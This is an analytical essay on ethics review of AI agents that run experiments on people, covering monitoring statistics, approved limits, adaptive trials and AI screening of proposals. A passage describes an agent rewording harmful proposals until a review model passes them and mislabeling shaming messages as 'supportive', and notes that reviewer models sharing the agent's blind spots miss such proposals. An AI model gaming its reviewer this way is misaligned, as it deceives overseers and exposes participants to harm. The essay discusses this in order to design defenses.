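Monitoring can show that a study is harming people, but it takes many participants to show that a study is safe. If each participant has the same chance *p* of injury, the probability that none of *n* participants is injured is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the highest injury rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with observing no injuries.

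None of the 288 participants was harmed, and 3/*n* is about 1%, so the study rules out only rates of harm above roughly one in 100. A harm that affects one person in 1,000 would not appear in about three out of four studies of that size.

This problem gets worse when an agent keeps changing the experiment's design. If each version of a text reaches 200 people and hurts none of them, the true rate of harm for that version could still be as high as 1.5%. Twenty such versions would reach 4,000 people and lower the upper limit to 0.075%, but that limit applies to the average across versions, so one of them could still be far more dangerous than the rest.

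Suppose that a sentence the agent carries over from one version to the next injures one reader in 1,000. On average, 1,000 people will read it before the first injury, and about 3,000 must read it for a 95% chance of at least one injury. At 200 people every six hours, the sentence will have reached 1,000 people on the second day and 3,000 on the fourth. Because injuries also take time to be discovered, the table assumes that the laboratory hears of the first one a week after it happens and then stops everything at once.

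| Who runs the experiments | People exposed per day | Average number exposed before the halt | Average number injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human team, 200 people a month | 7 | 1,050 | 1 |
| One agent | 800 | 6,600 | 7 |
| Ten agents in parallel | 8,000 | 57,000 | 57 |
| A hundred agents in parallel | 80,000 | 561,000 | 561 |

Nearly all of the harm in the last two rows occurs after an injury has happened but before the report of it arrives. Agents running parallel studies also need to share their reports. If reports arrived immediately, ten agents using the same sentence would expose about 1,000 people in total before the first injury stopped them all. If each agent stopped only for an injury in its own study, the total would be about 10,000.

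These figures assume that a single injury is enough to raise the alarm. FDA's draft points out that this is true of some conditions, such as a sudden loss of white blood cells, but not of events that would have happened to some participants anyway, such as heart attacks among older people. If an experiment doubled a risk from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, investigators would need about 47,000 people, split into two equal groups, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. One agent would take 59 days to reach that many people, and the text would have injured more than 20 of them by then.

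Defenders of monitoring can fairly reply that a board could not have found a one-in-1,000 risk by reading the protocol either. That is true when nobody understands how the harm would arise, but a reader who knows something about medicines would see at once that a sentence telling patients to double a missed dose is dangerous. Monitoring works best against unforeseeable harms that appear quickly, and is a wasteful way to discover harms that a reviewer could have seen in the text.

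### Harms that nobody measures

An automatic halt responds only to the measures someone chose to monitor. Deception rarely shows up in them, because participants who believe a false cover story have no reason to complain. Loss of privacy is similarly hard to detect, because patients don't notice when an agent joins two datasets and works out who they are. Facebook would not have learned from an alert for slow pages that users objected to being part of its experiment on their emotions.

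Schneider answers that society already tolerates such harms from journalists. They invade privacy and damage reputations every day in ways that researchers would consider unethical, and no board approves their questions in advance. Hyman doubts that boards protect confidentiality anyway, since their members would have to understand data collection and storage better than researchers in the field do.

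Hyman's point is stronger. People who talk to a journalist usually know it and can complain about the article, but someone in a covert online experiment may never learn that it took place. Supporters of monitoring could extend it to the agent's actions as well as its results. Software could flag any attempt to link a name to a medical record, or any message that contradicts what participants agreed to, before anyone suffers a measurable injury. Someone would still have to decide beforehand which actions to flag.

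### Suing over an agent's experiment

Liability is supposed to make people careful before an injury and to compensate for it afterward. Its large advantage over the Common Rule is that an injured person can sue a private company that no IRB oversees. Schneider's supporters also point to other pressures. In The Incidental Economist's *Should IRBs be dismantled?*, the law professor Nicholas Bagley, a friend of Schneider's, quotes the book on funders that check ethics and on researchers who stand to lose their reputation, money or job.

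*The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards*, a hostile review of the book in Pacific Standard, objects that funders may have conflicts of interest and that lawsuits come "much too late." It describes the case of Dan Markingson, a man with a psychotic illness who died in 2004 after researchers had coercively enrolled him in a study of antipsychotic drugs. A board had reviewed that study, so the case hardly shows that prior approval works. But it doesn't support monitoring either, since the researchers ignored the concerns people raised as Markingson got worse.

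Courts can also go wrong, as Hyman warns despite wanting less prior review. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger*, participants in a Baltimore study of cheaper ways to reduce lead paint dust said it had exposed them to unsafe levels of lead. The trial court ruled that researchers had no general duty of care toward participants. On appeal, Maryland's highest court only had to decide whether such a duty existed, but it condemned the whole study and compared it to Tuskegee and Nazi experiments. The case went back to the trial court and ended in dismissal. Hyman, who thinks the study was well designed, takes the ruling as evidence that judges would not necessarily do better than review boards. If judges are that unpredictable, researchers cannot easily tell how careful they need to be.

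Agents make liability harder to enforce. A claimant has to learn that the experiment happened, show that it caused the injury, and find a defendant with money. The agent's log might prove causation, but the laboratory holds it. Responsibility may be spread over the company that built the model, the firm that turned it into an agent and the person who typed in the goal, each of whom can blame the others. If that person is a hobbyist with few assets, winning a case against them is worth little. And if an agent costs 10,000 people $20 each, nobody will hire a lawyer to recover their share of the $200,000 total.

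Schneider says that if existing sanctions are too weak, the law can add more or harsher ones. For agents, the law could name the person or organization that starts the agent as the defendant, let many people with small losses sue together, and require insurance before an agent may experiment on anyone. Of these measures, insurance would best ensure that victims get paid. But an insurer would want to know what the agent might do before setting a price and could refuse to cover a plan it disliked, so researchers would need permission from an insurance company instead of an ethics board.

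## Approving limits instead of individual experiments

Requiring approval for every redesign leaves an agent idle for most of a project, while monitoring may reveal a dangerous message only after people have read it. In a third approach, the board approves a whole range of experiments once, in advance. It decides whom the agent may study, what the agent may do to them and how it may choose each new experiment. The agent can then run any experiment within those limits without further approval.

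US boards could already do this, because the amendment rule applies only to departures from what a board has approved. MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), developed by a task force from hospitals, universities, review boards and technology companies, recommends something similar for studies in which AI is the treatment or directly influences it. It advises boards to ask whether the AI can adapt during a study and within what limits, and to decide beforehand what level of risk would require an amendment and a second review.

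### An agent that tests exercise messages

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant wants to know which text messages get inactive adults to walk more. It recruits 1,200 volunteers for six weeks and has an agent design a new experiment every two days. Six weeks of messages are hardly a "brief" intervention, so the study is probably not exempt, and the laboratory asks its IRB to approve these limits:

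| Part | Limit in the exercise study |
|---|---|
| Eligible participants | Adults aged 18 to 64 who passed a health screening and agreed to receive messages that change during the study |
| Materials and their intensity | Messages built from 30 templates, suggesting at most 20 minutes of walking at an ordinary pace |
| Total exposure per person | One message a day and 30 points over six weeks; a plain reminder costs 1 point, a comparison with other participants costs 3 |
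| Data collected | Step counts, whether the person opened the message, and any reply |
| Total sample | 1,200 people |
| Events that stop the study | Chest pain, fainting or a fall during a suggested walk; more than 5% of participants leaving within a week |
| Changes that go back to the board | Anything outside these limits, and any change to the rule for choosing experiments |

The rule for choosing experiments matters as much as the limits, since it determines which permitted experiments people will undergo. Here, each experiment compares two kinds of message, with 200 people in each group, drawn at random from those who have enough points left. The agent keeps the kind of message that led to more walking and changes one feature of it for the next experiment. It also has to report every experiment, including those that found no difference.

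The reporting requirement comes from a proposal for research in which AI agents are the subjects rather than the researchers. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that researchers should define all the variants they plan to explore and then report the results from every one. They may adapt a study in stages if they write the decision rules first, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot group gets more than 90% right. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. An agent permitted to run thousands of experiments on people could likewise find whatever result it was looking for, and the board would have accepted risks to participants for a false finding.

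The agent first compares reminders sent at 8 a.m. with the same reminders sent at 6 p.m., and the evening group walks more. It then proposes to compare evening messages that suggest a length of walk with ones that suggest a place to go. A program that the agent cannot alter confirms that the templates cover both kinds of message and that the participants have enough points. The second experiment starts within minutes, without a board member reading the plan first.

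After the sixth experiment, the agent finds that messages work better in dry weather and asks for participants' locations so that it can check the forecast. The approval does not cover location data, and a few weeks of it would show where a participant lives and works, so the laboratory must submit an amendment. If the laboratory asks only for postal codes, a single reviewer might approve the amendment as a minor change. Meanwhile, the agent can run other experiments within the limits, so the wait delays only one line of inquiry.

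After the twelfth experiment, the agent finds that the least active participants gained the most. It proposes to recruit people who are recovering from heart attacks and urge them to climb stairs quickly. The proposal breaks the limits on participants and intensity, and the risk is no longer minimal. The full board has to meet, preferably with advice from a cardiologist, and would probably treat the proposal as a new study.

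If the agent stays within the approved limits, its 21 experiments take 42 days. Waiting a week for ethics review before each of the 20 redesigns would extend that to 182 days.

### Medical trials that change by a rule

Cancer researchers have long used rules of this kind to find a tolerable dose of a new drug. In the common "3+3" design, they fix the list of doses and the definition of a serious side effect in advance. They then give the lowest dose to three patients. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three has one. Otherwise they stop increasing the dose.

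A board can calculate how such a rule will behave before anyone takes the drug. If a dose seriously harms a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that the trial moves on to a higher dose is (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>. That is 49% when *p* is 30%, and 17% when *p* is 50%. If the board finds these figures too high, it can ask for a stricter rule. Nobody can do the same calculation for an agent that decides what to try next by reasoning about earlier results.

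In response-adaptive randomization, investigators fix the treatments and a formula that uses the results so far to set each new patient's odds of getting each treatment. *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* explains that the odds usually start equal and then shift toward whichever treatment seems to be doing better. It calls the method one of the most controversial features of adaptive trials. One worry is that if the worse treatment does well early by chance, more patients will receive it. RECOVERY, the large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, kept its odds fixed.

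Platform trials go further, because researchers can add and drop treatments throughout the trial. REMAP-CAP, which studies severe pneumonia, has recruited more than 13,000 patients in over 300 hospitals since 2016, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*. Its researchers group treatments into "domains" of alternatives, such as different antivirals, and one patient can take part in several. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains that a platform trial has a core protocol with its aims, outcomes and decision rules, which ideally never changes. Appendices describe the individual treatments.

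In REMAP-CAP, however, researchers still had to submit every added domain or treatment for approval as a substantial amendment, as *Hurdles for the Delivery of Multinational Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Hout, Mouncey and colleagues, 2025) reports. Testing 44 treatments in Europe took 232 approvals across 19 countries, counting both first applications and amendments. Outside the United Kingdom, the median approval by regulators and ethics committees took 109 days before the pandemic and 115 during it. In the United Kingdom, it took 19 days before the pandemic and 8 during it.

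Under REMAP-CAP's core protocol, researchers could test new treatments without starting a new trial for each one, but they needed an amendment to add a treatment. An agent that thinks up a new kind of message is making a comparable change.

### Health apps that choose when to send a prompt

Some trials of health apps come closer to the exercise example because software makes the decisions. These trials use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, measures the results and gradually favors the actions that work.

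HeartSteps is an app that suggests short walks. According to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), its first trial gave 37 inactive adults a 30% chance of a suggestion at each of five times a day for 42 days. The researchers used the results to design an algorithm for a 90-day trial with people whose blood pressure was slightly high. According to *Did we personalize?* (2023), the chance of a suggestion stayed fixed for the first week of that trial. The algorithm then adjusted it for each person every night. It sent fewer suggestions to people who stopped responding, to give them a break.

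The researchers had fixed the number of decisions per day, the kind of suggestion and the learning method, so the algorithm controlled only whether to send a suggestion. People made the larger changes. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that the participants, technology and content all changed over four deployments.

Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, had similar limits. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 participants that an IRB at the University of California, Los Angeles approved. The algorithm decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each person a prompt, making up to 11,060 decisions, and updated its method once a week. A separate program picked the prompt at random from a prepared collection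 (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*). The team also kept the probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 100%, and staff checked every day that nobody was getting too many or too few prompts.

People still had to step in. The trial's record of engineering problems lists seven faults that affected the algorithm on 14 days, and the largest affected 24 participants at once. The team had prepared for such failures. When the algorithm crashed, each phone used its last saved schedule, and when the algorithm could not read its own data, it sent prompts with 50% probability. Another error made seven participants' data unusable.

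MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis, automatically checked how many prompts it sent, including each person's total over seven days. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), neither MiWaves nor the other trial it covers ever sent an unreasonable number. But on the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants and the algorithm did not receive the updated list, so it gave some people decisions meant for others. The developers fixed this within a day. The checks could not catch the error because everyone still got a reasonable number of prompts.

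These trials are good evidence that software can make thousands of decisions about people within limits that a board approved. They are much weaker evidence about agents that write their own messages, because the algorithms chose only whether to send a prompt.

The benefits can also be small. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports a randomized trial with 7,711 people. In the first month, participants who received messages chosen by a learning algorithm increased their walking by 676 steps a day, compared with an increase of 390 in the control group. The difference of 286 steps had shrunk to 201 by the second month. A board reviewing an exercise agent would have little benefit to weigh against a risk of serious injury.

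### Change control plans for medical devices

FDA approves limits for a different purpose, which is to let manufacturers update medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

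A plan has three parts, according to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a staff webinar on the previous version of the guidance. The manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Staff recommended limiting a plan to a few specific changes, with clear boundaries for any that happen automatically.

Their example was software that highlights possible cancers in images made with a special drug. The plan allowed the manufacturer to make the software faster if it stayed as accurate. A retrained version that was 20% faster and equally accurate therefore needed no new application. Using the software with a different dose of the drug required a new application because the plan did not mention changing the dose.

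The makers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, followed this procedure when they retrained it under an authorized plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, on patients whose data had not been used in the training.

Most manufacturers have not used the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 AI devices from 2024, of which only 28 had a plan. The European Union is considering similar plans, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that they cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that manufacturers of innovative devices often can't do this. The problem is worse for research agents, since laboratories use them partly to find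 things that nobody anticipated.

### Messages that nobody can list in advance

A drug trial has a short list of doses, and Oralytics had two options at each decision. An agent that writes freely has far more options. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, it could produce 10<sup>120</sup> different 40-word messages. Nearly all of them would be nonsense, but the sensible ones would still be too many for a board to read.

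Text also lacks a reliable scale of intensity. A board can approve every dose of a drug up to a maximum because if a patient tolerates 20 milligrams, 10 milligrams is usually safe too. But two messages that differ by one word can have very different risks, such as advice to take one tablet or two after a missed dose.

Templates solve this by limiting the number of possible messages. If each of the 30 exercise templates has two blanks with ten options each, there are 3,000 possible messages, and a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each can read them all in about eight hours. With four blanks per template there are 300,000, which would take the reviewer about five months of full-time work. Templates therefore have to be quite rigid, and the laboratory loses much of the benefit of an agent that can write.

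A better compromise might be for the agent to write messages in batches. It could draft 500 before the study, a person could read them in an hour and a half, and the agent could then use the approved ones in any order. While the agent tests the first batch, the person reads the next. This removes most of the waiting, and a person still reads every message before participants see it.

A board could instead describe acceptable messages in words, for example by banning anything that shames the reader. But then a researcher, the agent or a second program has to decide whether "Most people in this study walked further than you yesterday" is shaming. That message may motivate one person and humiliate another who has a bad knee. Whichever of them decides is doing part of the board's job.

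### Permitted steps that add up

An agent can also stay inside every limit and still end up with a study the board would have refused. In the exercise study, each person takes part in seven experiments on average and gets 14 messages. If messages comparing people with other participants work best, the agent will send them more and more often. One such message is harmless, but 14 could make an inactive person feel like a failure.

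The points form a cumulative exposure budget. Fourteen comparisons would total 42 points, so the limit of 30 stops them after the tenth. Radiation safety officers use the same principle when they add up a worker's dose over a year instead of judging each exposure separately. The seven-day check in MiWaves is a simple version that counted prompts without weighing their content.

Oralytics used a softer method, which Trella and colleagues describe in their paper on monitoring. The team subtracted a penalty from the algorithm's reward when it sent a prompt to someone who had recently received many. A penalty discourages overuse, but an agent will still send the prompt if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. A budget enforced by a separate program does not have this weakness.

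Somebody still has to decide how heavily each type of message counts against the budget, and it is largely a guess that a comparison burdens people three times as much as a reminder. The laboratory could ask participants how they felt about different messages and propose new weights to the board, but the agent should not be able to change the weights itself. A budget for one study also does not protect a person who joins four studies at once, unless the laboratories share their records.

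A budget limits what happens to each person but does not stop the study as a whole from becoming one the board did not foresee. An agent rewarded when participants walk more may raise the length of the walk, the frequency of messages and the social pressure to their maximums together, although the board expected only one of them to be high at a time. The board can guard against this by reviewing the most demanding combination the limits allow as if it were the entire study, and narrowing the limits if it would refuse that study.

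FDA's plans offer another safeguard. The webinar advised manufacturers to compare each changed version with the original device and assess the combined effect of all the changes. An ethics board could require a similar comparison after every ten experiments and let its approval lapse if the laboratory did not provide it.

### Limits that are too loose

Investigators have a reason to ask for wide limits because each amendment they avoid saves them time. Boards may agree because a range sounds harmless in the abstract. A board that approves "encouraging messages to healthy adults" may not picture a text at 5 a.m. telling someone that their children will miss them if they die young.

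The precedents suggest that cautious regulators may set limits too narrowly. FDA asks for a few specific changes, and REMAP-CAP needed permission for each new treatment. Limits this narrow are safe, but an inventive agent would have to return to the board so often that they would save little time.

A board could start with narrow limits and widen them as evidence comes in. HeartSteps researchers did something similar when they ran a trial with fixed odds before letting an algorithm change them. A board could also ask someone to search for the worst experiment the proposed limits would permit, and tighten the limits until the worst experiment still allowed is acceptable. This search takes more imagination than checking a list, and an agent could help with it.

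Sampled review checks limits already in force. Board members read a random selection of the experiments after the agent has run them, and narrow the limits if they find any they would have refused. The selection has to be large to be reliable. If five experiments out of 100 were unacceptable, reading ten at random would give the board only a 42% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the board would have to read 45.

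The board could do better by mainly reviewing experiments that came close to a limit or used unfamiliar wording. If all five bad experiments were among the 20 that looked most unusual, a random sample of ten from those 20 would include at least one bad experiment 98% of the time. But the board has to know what unusual looks like, and a harmful message can look ordinary.

Like other forms of monitoring, sampled review comes too late to protect people who have already taken part. If a message could cause serious injury, for example by telling someone to exercise through chest pain, the board would need to exclude such material from the start or have a person read each new message before anyone receives it.

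## Letting software review the proposals

If a person has to read each new message before participants receive it, an agent can't work faster than that person reads. A language model can assess a proposal in about a minute, so some ethicists and engineers want software to do some or all of the reading.

There may also be too many proposals for people to review. This has already begun to happen to grant funders. *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, a seminar report from the Research on Research Institute, says that applications to 12 funders rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025, and that agents are driving the cost of each additional application toward zero. Ethics boards have little capacity for a similar rise. The bioethicist Joel Seah says in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* that some American IRB offices consist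 of one person.

### Chat-IRB

The best-known proposal, *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025), suggests that each ethics board should have its own language model. Developers would take a general model and train it further in two stages, first on regulations and the research ethics literature, then on the board's own records, including past protocols, decision letters, questions to researchers and minutes of meetings.

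Before the model answers, a search program would also find the relevant passages in the board's policies and past decisions and add them to the model's input. The model could then use a new policy as soon as someone added it to the collection the program searches, and reviewers could see which documents an answer relied on.

The software would screen new applications for missing information and ethical concerns, and recommend exempt, expedited or full review. It would draft a preliminary report with a tentative assessment of risks and benefits. It would also check the board's planned decision against earlier ones, and the protocol against the consent form. During meetings, members could ask it for precedents or literature.

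In the study of how to explain a medicine, such software might flag that the agent now plans to recruit only people over 65 while the consent form still describes adults of all ages. It could find the board's decision on a similar study and suggest that a single reviewer handle the amendment. But people would still make the "difficult judgement calls and final determinations", so the agent would still have to wait for a person.

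Porsdam Mann and colleagues report no test results and call for pilot studies. They would validate the software by comparing its output with past human decisions, and retrain it wherever members later overruled it. Both steps treat the board's decisions as the right answers. Boards often disagree, so each board's software would learn that board's habits, including its mistakes. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that the records may contain biases and recommend audits to find them.

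### Tools that advise the researcher

*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype that has no role in the board's decision. Grohmann heads the ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research institution. Austrian law requires ethics review for biomedical research but not for social science, so many social scientists have no committee to ask. They can enter their field, country and proposal on EthicAlly's website, and within 30 to 60 seconds Claude Sonnet 4 returns a report with a risk score from 1 to 5 and suggested changes. The site does not accept clinical research.

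Grohmann does not claim that AI could automate a committee's oversight, and criticizes Chat-IRB for moving in that direction. A model may give different judgments of the same proposal, and the reasoning it displays may not match how it reached its answer. If a model's mistake leads to a participant being hurt, it may be unclear who is responsible. A model trained on the decisions of a committee that distrusts interviews and fieldwork would reproduce that bias.

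These worries are reasonable, but Grohmann overstates the contrast between EthicAlly and Chat-IRB by presenting Chat-IRB as a plan to automate review "partially or completely." Both tools leave the decision to people. EthicAlly's report goes to a researcher, who can ignore it, while Chat-IRB's goes to a board, which may be tempted to adopt it when busy.

Some universities already use tools of both kinds. App State, a public university in North Carolina, has offered applicants an AI proofreading tool since June 2025 because more than 80% of its applications need edits. The tool comments on risks, recruitment, and whether a study might be exempt. The office that handles applications at Northeastern University says in *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* (2025) that it uses AI platforms like Claude every day to draft feedback, and it encourages researchers to use them too.

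Advice alone would not restrain an agent. A laboratory could program its agent to stop whenever EthicAlly's score reached 3, but the score would then determine which experiments run, and Grohmann rules out that use.

### Tests on older models

Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave four language models seven validated case studies and asked about eligibility criteria, vulnerable participants, information for the consent form, risks and benefits, and whether a placebo was justified. The manuscript dates from 2023, so the models are at least that old. All four answered every question, mostly in similar ways. But with a single prompt, they did poorly in some cases at judging placebo use, identifying risks and suggesting ways to reduce them.

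Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) explain in *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?* that using several prompts produced better answers. That helps a board member who already suspects a problem and asks again. An automatic screen could check every proposal against many questions, but only about problems someone had thought to list.

Later tests mostly covered clerical work. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* summarizes a study in which AI tools gave guidance on the criteria for expedited review and drafted operating procedures. The study's investigators still wanted people to check the output.

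In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o extract facts from Japanese research documents, ten times for each task. Both models got the study design and the risks and benefits right every time. GPT-4o fully captured the aims and background in eight of ten attempts, and GPT-4 in three. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a tailored prompt, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants in every run, but with an ordinary prompt it listed three to eight. A board that weighed risks against those lists could reach different decisions about the same study. One person graded the results, and the study did not test ethical judgment.

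*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* describes a British test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot answered 32 standard questions about whether the participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications met national standards. Two reviewers, who did not know which model had produced which answer, rated 78% of Claude's answers "very good," compared with 57% of ChatGPT's and 45% of Copilot's. Claude took about seven minutes on average and Copilot 23.

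Newer models have replaced all of these and would probably do better. But even a perfect score on these tests would not show how many dangerous studies a model would let through.

### Mirror and automatic approval

No published proposal from 2026 appears to let software approve research on people without human involvement. The closest is a Chinese system that, according to *Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026), "automates expedited review" of minimal-risk studies, although it produces a compliance report.

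Mirror turns regulations into short rules with four parts: a condition, a responsible party, a word such as "must," and an action. One rule might read "if the study enrolls children, the investigator must obtain a parent's permission." For each application, the software selects every rule that might apply and finds the five most relevant passages in the documents. A small model trained on about 41,000 questions and answers about ethics then decides whether the application breaks each rule.

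The developers tested Mirror on 100 real, de-identified applications in which experts had marked the violations. They also ran general models on the same applications, first alone and then with Mirror's rules and retrieved passages.

| Model | Violations found without the rules | Violations found with the rules | Correct share of flags with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 55% | 61% |
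| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 63% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 46% | 85% |
| Mirror's own model | not tested | 94% | 76% |

Written rules helped every general model, and training helped further in Mirror's own model, a retrained Qwen3-8B. That model still missed about one violation in 18. The applications were mostly for standard life-science studies, and the developers built both the system and the test. They also ran all the models without step-by-step reasoning, which may have hurt the larger models' performance.

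Under the Common Rule in the United States, an expedited reviewer has to judge whether the risks are reasonable, just as the full board does. An application can satisfy every rule on a list and still propose a cruel message. Ding and colleagues think expedited review suits automation because it relies on well-defined rules rather than deliberation, but that is not true of the American version.

Commercial software may go further than the research. The undated product page *Waypoint AI Compliance Agent* advertises instant "approval suggestions" and says lower-confidence cases go to people, but it is unclear whether anyone reads the other cases.

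### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose agents submit 10,000 proposals, 100 of them harmful. A software screen catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It sends people 95 harmful proposals and 495 harmless ones, so they read 590 instead of 10,000. The other five harmful proposals go ahead. About one in 1,900 of the proposals that pass the screen is harmful, compared with one in 100 of those submitted.

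The results depend heavily on how common harm is and how cautious the screen is:

| Harmful proposals | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones flagged | Harmful ones missed | Sent to people | Harmful share of those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 5 | 590 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 509 | 2% |
| 1% | 99% | 20% | 1 | 2,079 | 5% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 20 | 179 | 45% |

Software review would make a single agent's work much faster. In the earlier series of 20 six-hour experiments, a week of human review for each redesign stretched five days of work to 138. With software review, most redesigns would be cleared in a minute and only the flagged ones would wait a week. The software would wrongly flag about one of the 19 redesigns in a harmless series, so the series would take about 12 days on average.

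People also have to recognize the harmful proposals that the screen sends them. If they catch 80% of those they read, they will stop 76 of the 95, and 24 of the 100 harmful proposals will go ahead. If the same people read all 10,000 proposals with the same care, they would stop 80 and let 20 through. Adding a screen before human review can only let more harmful proposals through, unless the lighter workload helps the reviewers read better. In this example, they would have to catch more than 84% of the harmful proposals they see to stop more than they would without the screen. That seems achievable, since at an hour each, 590 proposals would take one reader about 15 weeks, while 10,000 would take five years.

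### When the reviewer and the experimenter are similar models

The 95% figure applies to agents' harmful proposals only if they are as easy to catch as the ones in the test, and they may be harder. An agent trained to avoid harm will discard many designs that it recognizes as dangerous, so the harmful ones it submits will tend to be those whose danger it failed to see. A reviewer built on the same model may well miss the danger too. The proposal also will not mention a risk that the agent never thought of.

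A second screen helps only if it catches harmful proposals that the first one misses. If each screen misses 5% of harmful proposals, and the misses are independent, only 0.25% get past both.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models share judgments. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* compared ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as reviewers of research abstracts. The models' ratings showed good to excellent agreement with one another but only moderate agreement with those of human experts, and reliability fell sharply on subjective criteria. However, models can agree without making the same errors, and these models were judging scientific quality rather than danger to participants.

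Mirror's developers give two more direct examples. They wrote ten fictional proposals with subtle problems and described the results for two. One was a family study of a hereditary disease, where genetic tests might reveal that a man was not a child's biological father. The other tested a herbal formula without evidence that each ingredient was safe for the patients. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, models from different companies, each missed both problems. Mirror found them in a second mode that simulates a committee of specialists questioning an investigator.

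This suggests that using review software from a different company may not be enough, but giving it a specialist's task may help. However, the developers chose which two cases to present. A board could learn more by secretly adding proposals with known dangers to those an agent submits and counting how many the software approves. People would have to write the added proposals, because software-written ones would have the same blind spots as the reviewer.

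### Proposals written to pass

When a researcher uses a tool like App State's to improve a draft, the study often improves as well. An agent can revise far more often, and it may learn to avoid the words that trigger a flag without making the experiment safer. If every rewrite of a harmful proposal had an independent 5% chance of passing, an agent allowed 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time, so about 64 of the 100 harmful proposals would go ahead instead of five.

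A laboratory can prevent this by sending every flagged proposal to a person, together with its earlier versions, and giving the agent no second attempt. It could also withhold the reasons for a flag, but honest researchers need those reasons to fix their designs.

A better defense is to screen what participants will experience as well as the proposal's description of it. An agent can describe a message as "supportive" when it shames the reader. If the software reads the actual messages and recruitment list, and a separate program prevents the agent from sending anything else, the agent gains much less from clever wording in the proposal.

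### Keeping human judgment

Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that board members will think less carefully about a study if software appears to have already done the hard part. They suggest training members to question the software's output, reminding them that it can be wrong, and setting rules for when human judgment takes precedence. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports a related fear that commercial boards might put efficiency ahead of thoroughness.

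The screening figures add to this worry. If only 16% of flagged proposals are harmful, a reviewer who approves every one will be right 84% of the time. If harm is ten times rarer, the reviewer will be right 98% of the time and may stop reading closely.

In SPIRIT's interview *Chat-IRB?*, Seah asks whether boards might be justified in deferring somewhat to software. Many boards lack real expertise in ethics, and Seah doubts that a short compulsory course provides it. If software proved more reliable than such a board, ignoring it could leave participants less safe. But members without that expertise could not tell whether the software's reasoning was sound. Seah also warns against treating a model's visible reasoning as a full explanation, and wants these tools validated as clinical AI is expected to be before boards rely on them.

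### Whether the law requires people

American law leaves the most room for software in reviewing the lowest-risk studies, because it does not require a board to decide which studies are exempt. At the University of Nevada, Reno, staff issue the determination letters, and board members can see the information on request (*566. Exempt Review and Approval*). Software could draft these decisions and, each time an agent redesigns its experiment, check whether the changes might end the exemption.

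For riskier studies, software cannot conduct an expedited review in place of a board member or vote at a full meeting. It fits most easily into the role of an outside expert, who can only advise. A reviewer who approved a thousand automatic recommendations a day might satisfy the wording of the rule, but would barely have examined the proposals.

Chinese rules for life-science and medical research also call for a committee of people, with experts in medicine, ethics, law and other fields, members from outside the institution, and attention to gender diversity. Mirror's simulated committee imitates this membership by using a character for each type of expertise and assigning the characters' genders at random, but it includes no people.

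Boards want clearer instructions, judging by *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) from Advarra, a company that runs commercial boards. Until regulators provide them, an American laboratory has one fairly safe way to let software clear experiments without waiting for a person. The board can approve limits in advance, name the software that will check each design against them, and require the agent to stop whenever the software cannot determine whether a design is within them. Private research outside the Common Rule and FDA regulations faces no such constraint, so a company doing that research could already make software its only reviewer.

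## Do boards reach the same decision on the same study?

Most of these proposals leave an agent's experiments dependent on a board's judgment. If boards would judge the same plan differently, participants' protection depends partly on where the laboratory is, and a laboratory that dislikes one board's decision has a reason to apply to another.

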